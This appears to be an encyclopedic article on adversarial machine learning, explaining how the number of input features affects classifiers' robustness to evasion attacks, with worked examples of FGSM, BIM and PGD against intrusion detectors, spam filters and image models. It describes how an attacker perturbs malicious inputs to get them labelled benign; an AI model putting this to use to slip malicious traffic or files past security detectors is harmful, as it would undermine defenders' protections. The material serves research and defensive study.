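# Input dimensionality and adversarial attacks: how the number of features affects a classifier's robustness

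## Features, attacks and the question of width

Input dimensionality is the number of features, or measured quantities, that a machine-learning classifier takes as input. In computer security, the classifier is often a detector that uses features of a file, an email, a web page or a stretch of network traffic to label it malicious or benign. The maker of a malicious object can sometimes get it labeled benign by altering it slightly so that its features change. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned models, disagree about whether using more features makes this easier or harder.

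One argument is that each added feature gives an attacker something else to manipulate. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed simplifying the inputs of image classifiers, arguing that input spaces are often larger than the task requires and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities. The opposing argument is that when a classifier uses fewer features, each has more influence on the decision, so an attacker may need to alter fewer of them. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the example of a spam filter with a reduced dictionary of words, which may do as well as before on ordinary mail but much worse against a spammer who edits the message. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, still describe it as unclear whether reducing features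 makes attacks less effective or creates new vulnerabilities. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) saw signs of both effects in intrusion detectors that used between 12 and 123 features.

### From a network flow to a score

A network intrusion detector usually works on flows, which are the sets of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. In the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, a widely used collection of simulated office traffic and staged attacks, a program called CICFlowMeter groups packets into flows and computes more than 80 statistics for each. The direction of the first packet counts as forward. A TCP flow ends when the connection closes, and a UDP flow ends after a set time limit. The statistics include the duration, the number of packets each way, the largest, smallest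 and mean packet size, the packets per second, the gaps between packets and the counts of various control flags. Many of these overlap, since one extra packet changes the count, the rate and usually the mean size.

The resulting row of numbers is the feature vector, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), and its length d is the input dimension. Encoding the measurements as numbers can increase d. A category such as the application protocol has no natural numerical order, so designers commonly give each possible value its own column holding 0 or 1. Partly for this reason, elShehaby and Matrawy got 123 features from a corrected version of the same dataset.

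Suppose a made-up detector uses three features, and a malicious flow lasts 12 seconds and contains 40 forward packets with a mean size of 500 bytes. Seconds, packets and bytes are not comparable, so designers usually standardise each feature by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the averages are 20 seconds, 15 packets and 300 bytes, and the standard deviations are 20 seconds, 50 packets and 200 bytes, the flow becomes x = (−0.4, 0.5, 1.0).

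The classifier turns this vector into a score and compares the score with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) writes the score as g(x) and labels the input malicious when g(x) is zero or more and legitimate when it is negative. The simplest score is linear, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b, where the w's are weights learned in training and b is a constant. With weights (−0.5, 1.0, 0.5) and b = −0.6, the flow scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the detector raises an alarm. The distance from the threshold, here 0.6, is the margin. A neural network computes its score through layers of intermediate quantities, but it compares the score with a threshold in the same way.

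### Evasion and the size of a change

An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives the wrong label. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data or the model beforehand. Biggio and colleagues write evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker starts from a malicious input x and looks for the input x′ with the lowest score g(x′) within a fixed distance of x. This distance is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. Their attacker makes the score as low as possible because a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly.

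Zhang and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to a malicious input that brings its score below zero. The average size of that change over many malicious inputs is called hardness of evasion. This measure is a distance, while attacks with a fixed budget are measured by their success rate, so the two kinds of result cannot be compared directly.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Most of the experiments on width assume white-box access. elShehaby and Matrawy concede that this is generous to the attacker, since outsiders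 can rarely inspect or query a company's intrusion detector. The usual defence is that it tests the worst case. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add the practical reason that an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute, attack it, and use the altered inputs against the original.

A budget is meaningful only with a specified way to measure the change, δ = x′ − x. For p ≥ 1, the p-norm raises the absolute value of each entry of δ to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 or L2 norm, and letting p go to infinity gives the L∞ norm. L0 counts the nonzero entries of δ and is called a norm only by convention.

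Suppose the attacker lengthens the example flow by 6 seconds and sends 20 fewer packets, without changing the mean packet size. In standardised units, this change is δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0). The table compares it with a change that moves all three features by 0.4.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) | δ = (0.4, −0.4, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features altered | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.2 |
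| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | about 0.69 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two changes are equal under L∞ and clearly unequal under the other three. An L∞ budget limits how much the attacker can change each feature, but not how many features they can change. An L0 budget limits the number of features changed, but not the size of each change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, contrast their own attack, which could alter every pixel of an image by a little, with an attack on face recognition that could alter only the pixels on a pair of glasses, but by a lot. For a spam filter whose features record the presence or absence of words, L0 is the number of words changed.

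The choice of norm matters to the dispute over whether more features make a classifier more or less robust. Under L∞, an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which fits the argument that more features give the attacker more ways to alter the output. The opposing concern, that a classifier with few features can be fooled by changing fewer of them, is easiest to state in L0, which counts the changed features.

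### Gradient-based attacks

Trying changes at random wastes most of the budget. A gradient-based attack instead uses the derivative of the model's loss, a number J that is large when the model is confidently wrong, to find out which way to push each feature. The best-known version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

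x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the true label, and ∇ₓ J contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature. The sign function reduces each non-zero derivative to +1 or −1, so the corresponding feature moves by exactly ε regardless of the derivative's size.

In the three-feature detector, FGSM raises the loss on a malicious flow by lowering its score, so it moves each feature against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.4, this gives the change in the right-hand column of the table, a longer flow with fewer and smaller packets. The score falls by 0.4 × (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.8, from 0.6 to −0.2, and the detector classifies the flow as legitimate. The hand-made change in the other column has the same L∞ size but lowers the score by only 0.55, to 0.05, so the detector still flags the flow. For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging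 change within the L∞ budget.

Neural networks are not linear, and the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one halfway along. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues therefore takes several small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The clipping step keeps every feature within ε of its original value. On 50,000 photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, BIM produced finer changes than the one-step method and fooled the classifier more often when ε was below 48.

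Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general form of the same method. After each step, it moves the input to the nearest point the attacker is allowed to reach, which under an L∞ budget amounts to the same clipping. It usually also starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a large part of why PGD became a standard test.

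The perturbation budget ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, a quarter of the full range. They used ε = 0.1 on colour photographs, where the data had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most intrusion studies standardise their features, which gives each numerical feature a standard deviation of 1, so ε is already in units of standard deviations. The budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 in Meymani and Razavi-Far are a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

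That puts all features on a common scale, though not always a sensible one. In the example, 0.4 of a standard deviation is 20 packets, which is more than the average flow contains, and subtracting it from a flow of five packets would leave −15. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an earlier paper by elShehaby and Matrawy, defends changing the feature values directly on the grounds that any change to real traffic eventually shows up as some change in the feature vector. However, many altered vectors correspond to no possible traffic.

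### Attack success and clean performance

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack changes the model's prediction from correct to incorrect. Clean performance is how well the same model does on unaltered inputs, and measuring it takes more than one number.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 flows are malicious, and a detector flags 950 of the malicious flows and 50 of the benign ones. Its accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, is 99%. Its recall, the share of malicious flows it flags, is 95%. Its precision, the share of flagged flows that are malicious, is also 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of benign flows it flags, is 50 out of 9,000, or about 0.6%. The F1-score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 95%. Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when attacks are rare, since a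 detector that never raised an alarm would still reach 90% here. With more than two classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and average the results to get macro-F1.

If an attacker then alters the 950 malicious flows that the detector caught, and 190 of them get through, the ASR is 20% and recall under attack drops from 95% to 76%. A weaker detector with a clean recall of 80% and the same ASR would end at 64%. Comparing models of different width by ASR alone can therefore hide a large difference in how many attacks each one misses.

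A low ASR may also reflect a weak attack. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make neural networks more robust, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded every time.

### Selecting features, and three meanings of their number

Designers shorten a feature list by feature selection, which keeps only some of the original features. Filter methods rank features by a property of the data, such as how much information each gives about the label, mostly without regard to the classifier that will use them. Wrapper methods train the classifier repeatedly on different subsets and keep one that performs well. Embedded methods select features during training, for instance through a penalty that drives some weights to exactly zero. The ordinary versions of these methods aim for good performance on data that hasn't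 been attacked, and Zhang and colleagues point out that none is designed around what an attacker might do with the selected features.

"Number of features" has at least three meanings in this literature. The most common is the number of input features, d.

Another count is the number of features that carry real weight in the decision. If the example detector had a weight of zero on packet size, it would still read three features, but an attacker would gain nothing by changing packet size. Of two detectors with 80 inputs each, one might spread its weight widely while the other relies almost entirely on five. For linear classifiers, Zhang and colleagues describe a measure called weight evenness, which runs from 0, when a single feature has all the weight, to 1, when all features have the same weight. Rankings of feature importance are a less precise guide, because filter methods compute them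 from the data before any model exists.

The last meaning is the number of features the attacker can change. In the PDF malware case that Biggio and colleagues studied, the attacker can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove it. In a network flow, the client that opens the connection chooses the forward packets, while the server sends the backward packets.

The attack surface consists of the features that the classifier gives weight to and the attacker can change, so its size need not follow the total number of features, d. Deleting 40 zero-weight features from an 80-feature model halves d but leaves the attack surface unchanged. Deleting one influential feature that the attacker could never change may make the model less robust, if retraining moves its weight onto features the attacker can change. After principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a smaller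 set of weighted mixtures, a classifier may take in only ten components while each component still depends on all 80 measurements, and the attacker may try to change any of them.

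## How small changes add up across many inputs

An attacker can change a classifier's score substantially by changing every feature slightly, provided that all the changes push the score in the same direction. For a linear score, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly from a formula that includes the weights as well as the number of features. Any prediction about the effect of input dimension therefore depends on how the weights change as features are added.

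### The largest shift in a linear score

Write the score as g(x) = w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. Neither b nor the original input affects this shift. Under an L∞ budget, the change that lowers a linear score the most is the FGSM one: each feature moves by ε against the sign of its weight, which contributes −ε|wᵢ|. The total is

largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

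so the L1 norm of the weights determines how much damage an L∞ attack can do. The weights of the three-feature detector, (−0.5, 1.0, 0.5), have an L1 norm of 2, which is why FGSM with ε = 0.4 lowered its score by 0.8.

Other budgets lead to other norms of w. Under an L2 budget, the attacker does best by moving along the direction of w, which changes the heavily weighted features most, and the shift is ε‖w‖₂. Under an L1 budget, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the shift is ε times that absolute weight. In general, Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p‖w‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches the bound. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm.

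*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also gives the formula for the smallest change that brings an input to the threshold, |g(x)| ÷ ‖w‖_q. The results below are for the example flow, whose margin is 0.6.

| Attacker's budget | Norm of the weights that matters | Its value | Smallest change that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
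| L2 | L2 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| L1 | L∞ (largest weight) | 1.0 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the attacker adds 6 seconds, drops 15 packets and reduces the mean packet size by 60 bytes. In the last row, the attacker drops 30 packets and changes nothing else.

Over a short enough distance, a neural network's loss is nearly linear in its inputs, and its gradient takes the place of w. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues show that an attack of size ε in the p-norm raises the loss by about ε times the q-norm of the gradient. This first-order approximation ignores curvature. To check it, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with several kinds of regularisation. The average size of the gradient predicted how vulnerable a network was almost regardless of how they had trained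 it.

### Why random noise mostly cancels

Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each feature moves by +ε or −ε. This change is as large as the attacker's in every norm and differs only in its signs. The expected shift in the score is zero, because each term is equally likely to raise or lower it. The standard deviation of the shift is ε‖w‖₂, whereas the attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. When all d weights have the same size, their L1 norm is √d times their L2 norm, so the attack moves the score √d times as far as typical noise, or ten times as far with 100 features. If a single feature carries all the weight, the two norms are equal and the attacker's only advantage is choosing the direction.

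Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, constructed a task in which an attacker could fool a linear classifier with a change of size 0.1 in any number of dimensions, while the amount of random noise needed to fool it grew with the number of dimensions. At 2,500 dimensions, the noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the attacker's change. Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves.

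Because random changes tend to cancel out, random noise is a poor substitute for attacks in training. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by FGSM. Adding +ε or −ε at random to every pixel during training reduced this error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM inputs reduced it to 17.9%.

### From d to √d

The best-known argument that more inputs make a model easier to attack comes from the same paper. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the L1 norm of the weights is mn, and an attack that changes each input by ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n even though ε doesn't, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier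 should ignore changes that small, but a linear classifier can't if the image has enough pixels. They attacked a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" predicted that neural networks would share linear models' vulnerability to small changes across many inputs, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

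The shift εmn grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same as n increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that it usually does not. Training normally starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. If n inputs each have variance 1 and the weights have variance v, their weighted sum has variance nv, and setting v = 1/n keeps this at 1. A typical weight then has size 1/√n, so the L1 norm of the weights is n × 1/√n = √n, and the attack shifts the score by ε√n. For the shift to be independent of n, the weights would have to shrink as fast as 1/n.

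The following table shows this for ε = 0.1 and an input with margin 1, with every weight equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. The feature counts are three of those in elShehaby and Matrawy's intrusion detectors. The last column shows the results if the weights stayed the size they are at 12 features.

| Features | L1 norm of w | Shift from attack | Typical shift from random noise | Shift from attack if weights did not shrink |
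|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.46 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 123 | 11.09 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 3.55 |

When the weights shrink, the attack overcomes the margin only in the 123-feature case. The crossover is at 100 features, but that number doesn't hold in general. For example, weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance have an average size of about 0.8/√d, which would reduce the shift at 123 features to 0.88, less than the margin.

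The example also holds the margin at 1 for all three detectors. If the added features are informative, the margin may grow with them and offset some or all of the larger shift. Real detectors may not show the steady rise in the table. In several of elShehaby and Matrawy's configurations, attack success fell between 12 and 30 features, then rose.

### Scaling the budget with the number of features

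The √d growth also assumes that the L∞ budget stays the same as the number of features grows. With weights of size 1/√d, the L2 norm of w is 1 for any d, so an attacker with a fixed L2 budget can move the score equally far whether the model has 12 features or 123. With a fixed L1 budget, the attacker can move the score less in the 123-feature model, because that model's largest weight is smaller.

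These fixed budgets allow less change per feature as d grows. Changing each of d features by c produces a change of L2 size c√d and L1 size cd. To keep the change per feature constant, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the budget for a p-norm attack at

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

With ε_∞ = 0.1, the L2 budget is 0.35 at 12 features and 1.11 at 123, and the L1 budget is 1.2 at 12 features and 12.3 at 123. The q-norm of the weights is d^(1/q) × 1/√d. Multiplying it by the Lp budget, ε_∞d^(1/p), gives a shift of ε_∞√d in every norm, because 1/p + 1/q = 1.

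They also justify the rule by signal-to-noise ratio. An image's L2 length grows as √d when its resolution rises, so an L2 budget that grows at the same rate remains the same fraction of that length. They suggest that this ratio corresponds roughly to what the human eye notices. People don't judge network flows by eye, so for an intrusion detector the rule is only an assumption that a longer feature list lets the attacker make a larger total change.

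### Deep networks before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for deep networks with random initial weights. Their Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. Theorem 5 extends the result to other feedforward ReLU networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a small patch.

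The theorems assume that the weights into a unit with k inputs have mean zero and variance 2/k. They also assume that weights in different layers are independent, that weights on connections leaving the same input or unit are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights. The change in each input matters equally only if all inputs have the same pattern of connections to the output.

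In the proof, the derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over the paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on. When the derivative is squared and averaged, the cross terms between different paths vanish. Each step back from a unit to one of its k inputs then contributes a factor of 2/k for the weight and 1/2 for the ReLU, or 1/k in total. This is also the probability of taking that step in a random walk that goes backwards from the output and chooses uniformly among each unit's k inputs. The average squared derivative is therefore the probability that the walk ends at the given input. By symmetry, this is 1/d for each of the d inputs, regardless of the number and width of the hidden layers.

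The theorems do not cover residual networks, whose connections skip over layers, or networks with average pooling. An average-pooling unit takes the mean of its k inputs, so each input gets a weight of 1/k, which is smaller than the usual 1/√k. A further theorem predicts that this dampens the gradients. In experiments, average pooling made trained networks more robust, but by less than the theorem predicted.

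A large gradient does not by itself prove that a small change will alter the label, but later work proved that small changes can do so in random networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower, a change of L2 size about ‖x‖/√d can alter the label of most inputs, and that gradient descent finds this change. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find such a change in random two-layer networks.

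Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They also found that it fails if the depth grows as a polynomial in d, because a random network then computes an almost constant function, and small changes cannot flip its output. They left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

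### Enlarged photographs

Training destroys the independence that Theorems 4 and 5 require, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treated the theorems only as a guide to orders of magnitude in trained networks. To test whether the √d growth still holds after training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. This raised the number of input values from 3,072 to 196,608 without adding information. The networks for the four sizes had the same number of parameters, and their filters covered the same share of the image.

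After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable as image size increased to a PGD attack that could change each pixel by 0.08% of its range. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes. Training on PGD attacks weakened the dependence on size, and strong enough training removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared. From then on, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every size, as if the networks first shrank the pictures back to 32 pixels.

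Adversarial training can do this because it penalises the norm that the attack exploits. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on the worst L∞ attack amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin of every training example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly showed that, for networks and small ε, training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient.

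Without that penalty, the gradients on training images shrank as training went on and stopped depending on image size, while those on test images grew and remained proportional to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that networks revert to something like their behaviour before training when inputs are far from the training data. Stopping training early, when the loss on test images was lowest, lowered accuracy somewhat but left the networks much less vulnerable.

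### Where the excess weight comes from

In a linear model, copied pixels offer a simple explanation for why the initial weights matter. All copies of a pixel have the same value in every training image, so gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount and never removes the random differences between their initial weights. These differences don't affect the output on clean images, where only the sum of the copies' weights matters, but an attacker can change each copy separately. This explanation is incomplete for deep networks, because a linear model has the same gradient on training and test images.

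Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover initial weights are not the main cause. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on data whose intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, is much smaller than the dimension of the input space. In their model, each cluster also has a small random offset in the unused directions. The network learns weights for these offsets, and on clean data their effect is like adding a constant to the score.

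An attacker can move inputs freely in directions in which the data doesn't vary. As the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension grows, the L∞ change needed to fool the network tends to zero, but the L2 change levels off. When the offsets are as large as the theorem allows, the bound on the L∞ change falls roughly as one over the square root of the gap, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations, starting from smaller weights made networks only slightly harder to fool. Adding plain grey borders to images of handwritten digits made trained networks easier to fool, even though the borders don't change the distances between images.

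The amount of training data also affects robustness. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses linear models that predict a number from one informative direction with variance γ and d nuisance directions with variance 1. When such a model is fitted to a single example, its weights are a multiple of that example's values, including the nuisance values.

Suppose γ is 100 and there are 1,000 nuisance features, each equal to +1 or −1 in the training example. With the best learning rate, γ/(γ² + d), each nuisance weight has size 0.0091. On new inputs the nuisance terms mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 1 for the quantity being predicted, and the mean squared error is only 0.09. But an attacker can move the prediction by 0.91 by changing every nuisance feature by 0.1.

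With 2,000 nuisance features, the same attack moves the prediction by 1.67. This growth is closer to proportional to d, as in the original argument, than to √d, because the strength of the signal mainly determines the size of the nuisance weights here. More data reduces the effect, because the nuisance parts of different examples point in different directions and partly cancel. With 100 examples, the attack moves the 1,000-feature model's prediction by only about 0.1. The 1/√d rule therefore describes the weights that training usually starts with, and trained weights can be larger or smaller than it predicts.

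### Real images at different resolutions

Copying pixels to enlarge an image isolates the effect of dimension, but extra inputs usually add some information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, shrinking them from an original size of 256 pixels a side. Vulnerability still rose with image size. However, adversarial training with PGD gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so discarding inputs was a worse defence than adversarial training on all of them.

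Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, where the task for the scenes was to identify the generator. The pictures were 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels a side. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the change needed fell about sixfold for the most robust networks on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones.

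Adversarial training made most of the networks more robust at each size but did not remove the trend. This does not contradict the 2019 result on enlarged photographs. In that study, the extra pixels were only copies, and training removed the dependence on input size only when it was strong enough to start reducing accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that the higher-resolution networks were usually more accurate on clean images, so they could still be more accurate under very small attacks.

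The √d rule with a fixed margin predicts that the squared change per pixel should have fallen 39-fold, because the number of pixels rose 39-fold. It fell by less than that for the most robust networks, but by about 130-fold for an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier on the AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the structure of the data or the design of neural networks.

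An earlier result partly conflicts with this. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested adversarially trained classifiers on photographs at resolutions from 192 to 384 pixels a side. They were most robust to L∞ attacks at 256 or 288 pixels, above the resolution used in training. For L2 attacks, the paper raised the budget in proportion to image width to keep the change per pixel constant. Under these attacks, the higher resolution improved robustness only marginally.

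The trend can reverse depending on how the change is measured. For the most robust food classifiers, the squared change per pixel needed to fool them fell sixfold as image width grew from 64 to 400 pixels. But the larger images had 39 times as many pixels, so the total L2 change needed rose about two and a half times. Measured by total L2 change, the classifiers with more inputs were harder to attack.

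## How to compare attacks on models of different width

Studies of security detectors reach different conclusions about how feature count affects robustness, partly because they measure attacks in different units. Some use the total change an attacker has to make, and others divide that total by the number of features. As with the food classifiers, the two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

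### Total change and relative change

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) measured attacks by the total number of words changed. They trained spam filters on 10,000 emails, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and simulated a spammer who could insert or disguise a limited number of words per message. All the filters did about equally well on unaltered mail. Under attack, a logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every number of edits. Zhang and colleagues also count changed words, but acknowledge that the result may depend on how many features a filter keeps.

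Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, called such comparisons unfair, because the same total change is a larger proportion of a smaller input. They take the smallest change that fools the model and divide its size by d^(1/p), the factor that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used to scale attack budgets:

normalised distance = ‖δ‖_p ÷ d^(1/p)

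If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible change to an input with d features has an Lp norm of d^(1/p). Dividing an attack's Lp distance by d^(1/p) therefore gives the distance as a fraction of that maximum.

Suppose one linear detector has 100 features with weights of size 0.1, and another has 25 features with weights of size 0.2. A malicious input has a margin of 1 in both detectors. The table gives the smallest change to the input that reaches each detector's threshold.

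| Measure | 100 features | 25 features | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 5 | 100 features |
| L1 ÷ d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 features |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| L2 ÷ √d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 features |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 features |

If the features are words that are either present or absent, a spammer has to change ten words to get past the larger filter and only five to get past the smaller one. But ten words are 10% of the larger vocabulary, and five words are 20% of the smaller one.

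Normalising makes it easy for a small model to look robust. If a designer cuts a detector from 784 features to 10, the raw L1 distance can fall 78-fold, and the raw L2 distance almost ninefold, before the corresponding normalised distance gets worse. Deleting 40 zero-weight features from an 80-feature model leaves the attack surface unchanged, but it doubles the normalised L1 distance and raises the normalised L2 distance by 41%. The L∞ distance stays the same.

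### Logistic regression with 10 to 784 features

Bao and colleagues tested their measure on logistic regression with an L1 (Lasso) penalty. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ‖w‖₁, and a larger λ drives more weights to zero. They varied λ to get models with different numbers of features, and set any weight below a small threshold to zero.

The experiments used three datasets. The first contained about 14,000 handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST, with 784 pixels each. The second contained 828 ransomware samples and 942 benign programs, described by how often they made each of 232 system calls. The third contained about 12,000 PDF files, roughly half of them malicious, described by 114 keyword counts. The attack was similar to PGD, and a binary search found the smallest perturbation budget at which it succeeded.

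On the digits, the average raw L1 distance was about three times as large for the full model as for the 10-feature model. The raw L2 distance was about the same at every size except the smallest, where it was lower. By these two measures, removing features either made no difference or made the model easier to fool. After normalisation, the 10-feature model's distances were 4 times the full model's for L1 attacks, 7 times for L2 and 10 times for L∞. On the ransomware and PDF data, normalised distances also rose as the number of features fell.

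Bao and colleagues averaged the three normalised distances into a security score and compared it with accuracy on clean inputs.

| Dataset | All features | Security score with 10 features, relative to all | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s and 9s | 784 | about 5 times | about 4.5 |
| Ransomware | 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6 |
| PDF malware | 114 | about 1.7 times | 0.3 |

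Removing fewer features reduces accuracy less. With 100 pixels, the digit model's score was about twice that of the full model, and its accuracy was 1.5 points lower. With 50 features, the ransomware model's score also doubled, with very little loss of accuracy.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. If the raw L1 distance is three times as large at 784 features as at 10, the normalised distance should be about 26 times as large at 10 features, not 4 times. Bao (2018), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Systems through Dimensionality Reduction and Denoising*, a master's thesis on the same three datasets, gives different figures for the digits: more than tenfold for L1, threefold for L2 and about 40% for L∞. Bao attacked only the 7s, which may explain part of the difference. Bao also points out that many pixels, especially near the border,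 are usually black. Dropping these pixels reduces accuracy only slightly, but it raises the normalised L1 and L2 distances whether or not the model becomes harder to fool.

### The L∞ result

This objection does not apply to the L∞ distance, because d^(1/p) goes to 1 as p goes to infinity, making the raw and normalised distances the same. The L∞ distance rises as features are removed, according to both the tenfold figure and the thesis, so normalisation does not fully explain the advantage of fewer features in this study. One sentence in the paper describes the distance as falling, but this appears to be a mistake.

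One possible reason is that uninformative features distort the decision boundary. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with made-up data in which only the first of two features differs between the classes. They trained linear classifiers on ten points per class. The classifier that used both features partly fitted the noise in the second, which tilted its boundary away from the ideal one. The classifier that used only the first feature had a boundary much closer to the ideal. In the thesis, Bao repeated the exercise 20 times, and the two-feature boundaries varied widely.

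The experiment does not show how much of the L∞ gain comes from removing features, because the penalty that removed them also changed the remaining weights. A large ‖w‖₁ makes a linear model vulnerable to L∞ attacks, and the Lasso penalty discourages it. Stronger regularisation could therefore make the model more robust to these attacks even if it kept every feature. A fairer test would compare the 10-feature model with a 784-feature model trained to resist L∞ attacks, or select the ten features by another method and then train without the penalty.

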